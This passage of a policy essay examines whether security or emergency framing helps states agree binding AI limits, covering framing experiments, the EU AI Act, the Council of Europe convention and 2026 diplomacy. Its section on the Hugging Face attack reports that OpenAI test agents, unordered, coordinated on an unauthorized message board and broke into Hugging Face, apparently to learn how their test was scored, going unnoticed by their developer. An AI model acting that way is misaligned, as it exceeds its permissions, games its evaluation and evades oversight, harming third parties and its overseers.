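Another weakness of comparing treaty members with other states is that states choose which treaties to join. Suppose 40 of 100 countries already plan to cut a pollutant by 30 percent and the other 60 plan no cut. If only the 40 join a treaty on the pollutant, members will cut it by 30 percent and nonmembers by nothing, even if the treaty has no effect. This bias can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, which would make those treaties look harmful.

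Political scientists debated this problem in the case of an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade. Jana von Stein argued that the rule mainly screened countries, attracting those that would have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) agreed that the selection bias was real, but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, and that selection explained little of the difference between her estimates and earlier ones.

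A statistical test of emergency framing would face the same difficulty to a greater degree, because speakers are most likely to invoke survival when a problem is severe and ordinary talks have stalled. Treaties with emergency framing might then do worse than others because they address harder problems, just as patients in intensive care die more often than patients in a general ward because they are sicker. A fair comparison would need problems of similar difficulty, including those on which talks failed.

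No large data set appears to allow this comparison. The published plan for Hoffman's review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed subgroups by policy field, enforcement, type of outcome, number of countries and research method, but not by framing or origin in a crisis. *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* introduced a database of 2,280 environmental treaties since the eighteenth century, coded for their contributions to health. Barbara Koremenos's data set on treaty design, a random sample of 234 agreements, marks security as a subject and records which cooperation problems the parties faced. A test of framing would also require reading the speeches behind each treaty and coding who claimed that survival was at stake and whether the other governments believed it.

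### Climate change as a security threat

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who sees which message. In one of the best-known tests of a security frame, in December 2010, researchers randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read one of three news articles about climate change. The articles had the same structure and were each about 610 words long. One described risks to the environment (376 readers), another risks to health (400) and the third risks to national security (351). Readers then clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry.

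Overall, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the national security article did the reverse. The difference in hope was only marginally significant. The backlash came mainly from readers the researchers had classified as doubtful or dismissive of climate change, who made up 31 percent of the sample and leaned conservative. The two sentences that most often angered them were a report that the Pentagon considered global warming a "key issue" and a claim that limiting it would also make the country safer.

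Campaigners had expected appeals to national security to persuade these readers. The researchers suggested that the readers resented seeing a value they cared about attached to a cause they rejected, or did not believe the claim. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the audience refused the securitizing move. But the experiment measured emotions rather than support for a treaty, and anger is hard to interpret. People already alarmed about climate change also clicked on more sentences that angered them in the security article, probably because the danger itself made them angry.

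Real audiences also hear opposing messages, so a later American experiment paired four arguments for climate action, including one about national security, with a message denying human-caused climate change. The four arguments had little or no effect on what people believed, while the denial lowered their belief in climate change and their support for cutting emissions.

### Messages about an AI arms race

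Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested security messages about AI in a survey they published in 2019, well before AI became a major political issue. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,000 Americans, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, which housed their research centre. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. The researchers told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short articles:

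- **National advantage.** A senior security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- **The danger of the race.** Elon Musk warned that it could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- **Common humanity.** Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for AI to serve all people rather than destroy civilization.

The participants then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even at the risk of a worse arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example through common safety standards, even if the United States lost some of its advantages.

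Only the article about the danger of the race had a clear effect, lowering readers' average agreement with military investment by 27 percent. None of the articles clearly raised support for cooperation. The common humanity article, the closest to humanity securitization, changed little, though it warned of the same war. Because the speaker and the wording varied together, the experiment cannot show why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not.

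The national advantage article didn't clearly raise support for military spending either, which is mild evidence against the fear that a little nationalist language will set off a race. But all participants had already read that a race was under way, so the experiment had no group without a security frame. Many participants also saw no conflict between the two policies. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29 percent also wanted more military investment.

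### Newer tests of AI messages

Campaigners have since compared warnings of extinction with other messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while warnings of existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

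According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also only ranks the messages. If all six raised support for a treaty by between 5 and 15 points, one would still come last. The outcome measured was willingness to sign a petition or contact a representative, not support for a treaty. However, Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to act on extreme risks from AI, so they had little reason to want existential risk to rank low.

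They also discuss an exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with influencing opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They argue that viewers could imagine nuclear war because they knew of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of other cities. If so, a warning about survival works best on people who remember a similar disaster, which favours the wide version of the necessity claim over the narrow one.

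People may accept warnings about AI without acting on them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement a year later. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Americans and Russians once ranked nuclear war similarly low.

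Polls that describe a policy in several ways offer a rougher comparison. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters. The table gives the percentage who supported each of four proposals.

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| A formal review process before release | 65 | 64 | 66 |
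| Federal national security testing | 59 | 56 | 65 |
| Coordination with allies on standards | 55 | 55 | 49 |

National security testing drew 12 points less support than safety testing. The label may explain some of the gap, but the proposals also differ in substance, since one is mandatory and the other puts the federal government in charge. The gap was larger among Democrats than Republicans, which matches the pattern for weapons messages in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey. Nothing in the table suggests that national security language widens support for AI rules overall.

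Reassuring messages about AI can weaken support for regulating it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans, in which a text about AI's benefits for the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. This does not show that a frightening message would increase support for regulation.

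The most direct test of whether a crisis changes attitudes to AI cooperation is also one of the smallest, with 40 American participants. Some of them played a US president who had to decide whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. The scenario did not measurably change their views on international cooperation. Nine in ten conservatives ordered the strike, compared with two in ten liberals, yet the two groups supported cooperation about equally. A companion experiment with 39 people led participants to question whether anyone could be trusted with sole control of superintelligent AI. It also had no measurable effect.

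Such small experiments can miss large effects. If answers on a seven-point scale typically differ from the average by a point and a half, an experiment with two groups of 20 people would fail to detect a true shift of one point almost half the time. Average support for a joint international project was also already between 5.6 and 6.1 out of 7, leaving little room for an increase.

No large experiment seems to have compared support for the same AI treaty when it is presented as a matter of national security, human extinction or product safety. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. If 55 percent of people supported the treaty when told it makes products safer, a researcher would need about 1,500 people per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 60 percent under another description.

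### Public support and what governments sign

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had a large enough sample but varied the proposed rules instead of the danger. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. The researchers combined these features at random, so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

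Respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points and international rules over national ones by about three. The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than in policing or the workplace. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose consent matters most. Similarly, the states that expected to need landmines stayed out of the ban on them.

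Respondents who thought AI was risky cared more about safety. But greater fear of a technology could also raise support for its military use if some people respond to the danger by wanting their own side to have it.

Rivalry can also make people want an agreement. In message testing in August, the consultancy Engagious (2026) found that some conservative American men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans who rated their country's dominance in AI as very important still preferred oversight by several countries or by public-private partnerships. Gallup found that support for American AI weapons depends on whether other countries develop them first.

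These attitudes resemble those of a state in a coordination problem, which will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. American voters went further in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, which reports that they chose safety rules even when the question warned that the country might lose its lead. But a respondent loses nothing by choosing restraint in a survey, whereas a government that chooses it may lose a weapon or an industry.

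Public opinion influenced some of the historical negotiations more than others. American consumers turned against spray cans before Congress acted on ozone, but the British public was mostly indifferent while its government resisted deep cuts, and Stalin could build a bomb without voters' consent. Sears's theory depends on what leaders believe and what their armed forces and scientists tell them, so a survey of the public cannot test it.

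The respondents closest to decision-makers in Lundgren and Tallberg's study were those with high incomes, good educations and managerial or professional jobs, though very few of them would ever have to decide whether to admit foreign inspectors to a laboratory. This group put less weight on safety than other respondents did, but its preference between national and international rules was not significantly different.

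## How AI rules and agreements have been framed since 2023

Since 2023, the two main binding texts on AI agreed between states have come from European organizations, which treated AI as a matter of product safety and human rights. Warnings of catastrophe have mostly accompanied non-binding declarations.

### Product law in the European Union

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonize national laws so that goods and services can cross its internal borders. The EU uses the same article to regulate toys and machinery. A second article, on data protection, is the legal basis for the Act's limits on police use of facial recognition.

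The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets conditions for others, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. If a company used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The company must then test the model, reduce its dangers, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the bans and 3 percent for neglecting the duties on models.

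The Act's preamble lists chemical and biological weapons and the loss of human control among the systemic risks. The Act's remedies are tests, safety margins and supervision, so in Corry's terms this is riskification.

Some of the politicians involved did speak of extinction. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted to the European Parliament a statement by researchers and executives that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties on general-purpose models with a code of conduct, largely to protect young European companies such as Mistral. They won some concessions, including lighter duties for many freely shared models. The warning may have helped the binding duties survive, but the Commission had proposed most of the Act before anyone in high office spoke of extinction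 from AI.

Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. A company that sells the same system to a hospital and an army must therefore still comply with the Act.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine those models' developers in August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

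### A human rights treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the talks, but China did not. The treaty, known as the Framework Convention, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day.

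The convention is based on human rights duties that its parties already have. Parties must assess how AI systems could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, offer remedies to people who are harmed, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each party may either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures, a choice the American negotiators reportedly wanted. Parties report to one another on what they have done, and no inspector or court enforces the convention itself.

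Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it had not taken effect by the end of 2025. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but doesn't have to carry out its terms.

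### Whether leaving security out was the price

Governments insisted on some of these exclusions. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act exempted only military systems. In December 2022 the EU's Council, where the member governments vote, widened the exemption to cover defence and national security.

But the founding treaties of both organizations had settled much of this long before. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from the organization's work, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the negotiators could hardly have traded away powers that their organizations never had.

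Leaving security out has also not been enough to make a text binding. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that covers only the "non-military domain".

| Measure | Main framing | Whom it legally binds | Military and national security uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Product safety and rights | EU members and companies that sell there | Exempt |
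| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Human rights | States that ratify, once enough have done so | Defence excluded, national security optional |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2024 | Development and rights | Nobody | Excluded |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Possible catastrophe | Nobody | Not its subject |
| American-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Responsible conduct in war | Nobody | Its only subject |
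| American controls on chip exports, since 2022 | National security, with China as the rival | Exporters | Their main purpose |

In November 2023 at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised only to cooperate on understanding and managing the danger. The declaration shows that rivals can agree that a technology threatens everyone without accepting any limit on it.

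National security concerns have also led to binding rules, but in one country's domestic law. American law forbids companies to export certain advanced chips to China without a licence. The United States imposed this limit on China's access without China's agreement.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also had a national security basis. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers to report on the training and safety tests of their largest models. Because this emergency power let Biden act without Congress, President Trump could revoke the order on his own, and he did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

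So far, states have agreed on binding AI rules with one another only through organizations that had no authority over their armed forces, and both texts came from groups of mostly friendly countries. The AI Act shows that governments can bind themselves on AI without first fearing for their survival, but it provides little evidence about how rival states would act, and many of the companies it restricts most heavily are American.

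### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts and statements about AI from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. They marked passages with 30 labels, such as "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often labels appeared together. They used the results to apply Corry's distinction between the language of threats and the language of risks.

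Biden's executive order mostly used the language of risk. "Regulation" made up 20.3 percent of the labels assigned to it, and "militarization" made up 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.3 and 10.7 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts studied used neither kind of security language.

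Across all the texts, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" seven times, partly because "risk" was about three times as common. As a share of mentions, the difference was smaller but still present: "regulation" appeared with about 6 percent of mentions of "risk" and 2 percent of mentions of "threat". For "militarization", the same adjustment nearly removes the difference, with shares of about 2 percent for "risk" and 3 percent for "threat".

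Scientific and technical groups were more likely to speak for humankind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the one-sentence statement that von der Leyen quoted as language about a threat to humanity. Statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, also mention catastrophe but call for a "prudent international governance regime", and the two researchers class these as risk language on behalf of humanity. Aschenbrenner's essays were among the exceptions that presented the United States and its allies as the ones in danger.

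The study recommends managing AI as a risk within ordinary policy, arguing that this would make cooperation easier and longer lasting. It does not test this claim, since it compares texts rather than what happened after them. Its choice of texts also makes institution, party and framing hard to separate, because a commission on national security will naturally write about military matters, and most of the threat-based government documents date from Trump's first term.

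Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also give some support to the case for emergency framing. They write that reporting duties like Biden's could belong to ordinary politics, as they do for medicines and aircraft, but that a system to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably have to be framed as a security issue first. They add that national security measures can help everyone. If a government makes companies guard their models so that China cannot copy them, terrorists will also find them harder to steal.

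### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, without anyone ordering it, agents that should have been isolated from one another broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. The research group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI did not realize that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had reported the break-in.

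OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later reported other hacking incidents, according to *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. In September an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew 153 million views in 36 hours. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

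By mid-September 2026, a damaging event had occurred and people who build AI had warned of risks to human survival. If either is enough to bring binding limits, one might expect some sign of those limits to follow.

On 16 September, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the executives' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. The German law professor Silja Vöneky says in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that human rights law already obliges states to reduce massive risks, even when their probability is low or unclear. She cites the Antarctic Treaty, which keeps the continent free of military activity and allows unannounced inspections of research stations. She thinks lawyers could draft a comparable treaty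 for AI if governments wanted one.

### Calls and pledges without legal force

On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to the Hindustan Times, the 22 leaders who endorsed it included those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The endorsers cited AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission.

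The call proposes regulatory remedies. Companies would face mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators access, while governments would adopt common standards and a way to share incident reports. The call also includes a suggestion that UN members consider a new international body to write standards, help check compliance and convene governments once AI passes certain thresholds, which are not specified. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 leaders supported the call by the end of October.

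Two days after the launch, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council. The briefing brought the warnings to the world's most prominent security forum but set no limits.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and supervision by company boards. The Associated Press headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

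France organized the next attempt. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as having signed on 9 November. Global News also names Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and xAI are not on the Canadian list.

The Paris signatories promised a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, clearer responsibility for everyone involved, and early warnings of serious incidents. The declaration is non-binding, though it promises "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

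### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made slightly more progress with each other than with other countries. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced in *Urgent* (2026) that the next round would take place in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the same timing from the White House.

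The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was under attack. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that the channel's usefulness depends on details that were still undecided in November, such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The channel would not restrict what either country builds, even if it worked perfectly.

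Economic officials ran the dialogue. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first round in September, and that the two sides prepared the next one through their trade talks. In a speech reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent described the dialogue as a way to manage risk and show that two great powers could combine competition with responsible leadership.

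Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in AI's military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific military limits. Neither side has published rules or a way to check them. Biden and Xi made a similar promise in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

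The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. There seems to be no public record of whether it took place, so it is uncertain whether the two countries met their deadline, unless the leaders' meeting counts as the promised exchange.

### Why no binding limit followed

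None of these responses to the July attack and the September warnings created a binding limit on AI or opened negotiations on one. Supporters of the crisis argument can reply that the attack was too small. It compromised a company's computers, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He may be right, but anyone can call a crisis too small after it fails to produce a treaty. The argument can be tested only if its supporters say in advance how large the crisis must be. The Chatham House paper avoids part of this problem because it set conditions in March, before the attack. Two of them, a body with authority to act and procedures ready to use, were largely missing.

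The short time elapsed is a stronger defence, since less than five months separated the attack from the beginning of December. The Chernobyl conventions took five months with guidelines already written, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Lee notes in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that an eventual global agreement could take years, and regards emergency channels as the minimum that countries can share in the meantime.

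Five months without a treaty is only weak evidence that a crisis like this one won't lead to one. As a rough illustration, if such a crisis gave a 50 percent chance of a binding treaty within three years, spread evenly over that time, the chance of a treaty in the first five months would be only about 7 percent. Someone who began evenly divided between this view and the view that such crises never lead to treaties should still give the first about 48 percent after five months without a treaty. The evidence from 2026 is strong only against the expectation of a quick result.

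Others may blame the framing. American leaders presented AI as both a shared danger and a contest in the same week. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but added that "whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead and that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). However, the best-known attack of the year had come from an American company's agents. Bessent's remark illustrates Wæver's worry that security language turns a common problem into a foreign one.

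On 13 November, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked American visitors for more cooperation on AI and opposed the overuse of security framing, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI*, from Vietnam's state broadcaster, VOV. He had an interest in opposing it, because Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. The leaders' call of September combined alarm with the ordinary language of testing and standards, but it did not win over either great power. Better framing might have helped, but the calmer version has not yet been more successful.

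The remaining explanation is that rivalry would have blocked limits however anyone described the danger. In *China's maritime playbook for AI*, Browne (2026) predicted in August that the United States and China would not agree to anything like arms control for powerful models, because China would see it as containment. Events have so far matched his prediction. The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. He told another reporter that he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". This second objection concerns money, and he might hold it even if China had no AI industry.

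Great-power rivalry also cannot explain why other countries have not made binding agreements with one another. The leaders who backed the September call could sign a treaty on testing without the United States or China. LaForge and Orr suggest that such countries open their combined markets only to companies that accept safety tests and independent audits, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined. They hope for a common plan by the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

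These countries have commercial reasons to hesitate. Shortly before Canada signed the Paris declaration, its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI took effect on 27 July, despite the attack on Hugging Face two weeks earlier. The Commission had proposed the delay the previous November to ease the burden on business.

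## Which features of AI match the precedents

The leaders who called for mandatory testing in September 2026 could open their markets only to AI that passes the tests, much as the ozone treaty's members restricted trade with outsiders. Whether that would work depends on how closely AI resembles a refrigerant, an airliner or a network protocol. The resemblance is fairly close for AI that companies sell but much weaker for the most advanced systems still in development.

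### Products on sale and models in development

A bank that buys an AI program to answer its customers has good reason to want a safe one, and the seller can withdraw a faulty version. In these respects, the program resembles an airliner or a refrigerator. Frontier development, the training and testing of the most capable models, is different because a developer can benefit from a model before selling it. A company can use the model to speed up its own research, and a government can use it to break into foreign networks.

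The same AI model is often useful both as a weapon and in business. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that such models are both weapons and the next big thing in business software.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a long-running dispute over whether governments should regulate models or only their uses. A rule on uses can't cover a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so a rule on models that applied only at release would not have stopped them either.

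Dario Amodei has since proposed rules for the earlier stage. In a 30 November post, reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he announced five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones.

### Eight features side by side

The AI column describes frontier development unless it mentions products. The last column gives the effect on the case for limits without emergency framing.

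| Feature | Ozone | Aviation | Internet protocols | AI in 2025–26 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A few chemical companies | A few makers of large airliners | Tens of thousands of networks | A few at the frontier, more close behind | Helps, but may not last |
| Substitute for the dangerous product | On the way by 1986 | Not needed | Not needed | Existing AI for many products, none for a strategic lead | Helps for products, hurts for development |
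| Harm that people can measure and trace | Yes, sometimes after years | Yes, through crash inquiries | Partly | Partly, with no agreed measure of danger | Hurts |
| Gain from restraint alone | Large for the United States | Yes, in safer flights | Yes for shared protocols, rarely for filtering | Disputed | Mostly hurts |
| Means of shutting outsiders out | Trade measure | Airspace and markets | Loss of contact with other networks | Chips and markets | Helps |
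| Military value | Very little | High, but the rules exempt military aircraft | High, but the protocols don't restrict attacks | High | Hurts |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Slow | Very fast | Hurts |
| Agreement among scientists | Partial in 1987, strong by 1988 | Strong | Strong enough to write standards | Weak on extinction, stronger on hacking | Hurts a little |

AI most clearly resembles the ozone case in its small number of producers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that frontier training is so expensive, concentrated and physically hard to hide that governments can regulate it as they regulate nuclear energy. It predicted that single training runs would soon cost billions of dollars, then tens of billions.

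But anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, whereas every tonne of refrigerant has to be manufactured. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new 'four as' framework to tackle key ethical challenges* summarizes a paper by Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, who say that better tools and ways of running existing models now bring real gains without new frontier training. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects today's frontier risks eventually to come from openly available models on consumer hardware if nobody intervenes. Having few producers therefore makes it easier to limit the next generation of models than the last one.

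Harm from AI is harder to measure than ozone loss. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), nuclear sites fall into hazard categories with set safeguards, while AI has no common way to tell when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic proposed to lawmakers that a risk count as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, a definition quoted in the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. That threshold is clear after a disaster, but a regulator deciding on a release would have to forecast the harm. Harm from AI is also difficult to trace to its source. For example, OpenAI did not recognize an attack by its own agents until the victim had reported it.

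Whether a country would gain by slowing down alone is disputed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to distil, which means training a model on another model's answers. This reduces the disadvantage of acting alone but may not remove it. For example, American AI might improve by 10 units a year and Chinese AI by 9, with 3 coming from China's own work and 6 from copying. If the United States halved its pace and the copied gains halved too, American AI would improve by 5 units a year and Chinese AI by 6, so China would be catching up even though it had slowed by a third.

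Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports a common American fear that regulation would give Chinese firms a "leg up", though some think the fear is unfounded because China regulates its own companies strictly. Companies sometimes hold back unilaterally. Amodei wrote in his November post that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is real restraint, but it is much shorter than the decades-long limits in the ozone treaty. No government seems to have an estimate for AI comparable to the one for CFCs, which projected that the United States would gain $65 in benefits for every dollar it spent on cutting them.

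Military value separates AI most sharply from the precedents. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, which had asked for restrictions on how its models were used, a "supply chain risk", according to the defence policy website War on the Rocks. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, though the government lifted the restriction within weeks (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). The companies encourage this view of their products. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opens by claiming that the countries that harness AI successfully will shape the century's geopolitics.

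Negotiators in Chicago dealt with the military value of aircraft by exempting air forces. The European texts contain the same kind of exemption for AI, but it leaves out much of what rivals fear from each other. It is also harder to apply to AI because a company and an intelligence agency can run the same model, whereas an airliner and a bomber are different machines.

AI also changes faster than governments usually write rules. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. ICAO took more than six years after the Delhi collision to adopt English tests for pilots. At the software rate, capabilities would grow roughly a thousandfold in six years. The trend may not last that long, but a rule written for today's models could be out of date before it took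 effect. ARI, an American policy group, therefore wants developers to tell the government every quarter how far they have automated their own research.

Scientists disagree about how bad the danger is. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Fist and colleagues examined its claims and found evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI or create severe risks. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI see little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, but accept that such software can do terrible damage. Governments agreed to the first ozone limits while scientists still disagreed about the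 Antarctic hole, so they could probably agree on rules against AI hacking before anyone settles the argument about extinction.

### Ozone: chips, markets and the missing substitute

Several proposals for AI cite the ozone treaty. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* lists it among the precedents for a draft AI treaty, but the speaker warns that these precedents show only that governments have done similar things before, not that the draft treaty would be normal. Schwab, in an online discussion of climate and AI governance, suggests making certain capability thresholds legally binding and penalizing those who stay out, for example by denying them market access. She attributes the ozone treaty's success to specific indicators that scientists gave policymakers. That overstates how precise the science was in 1987, when the size of the cut required by the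 treaty was largely a compromise.

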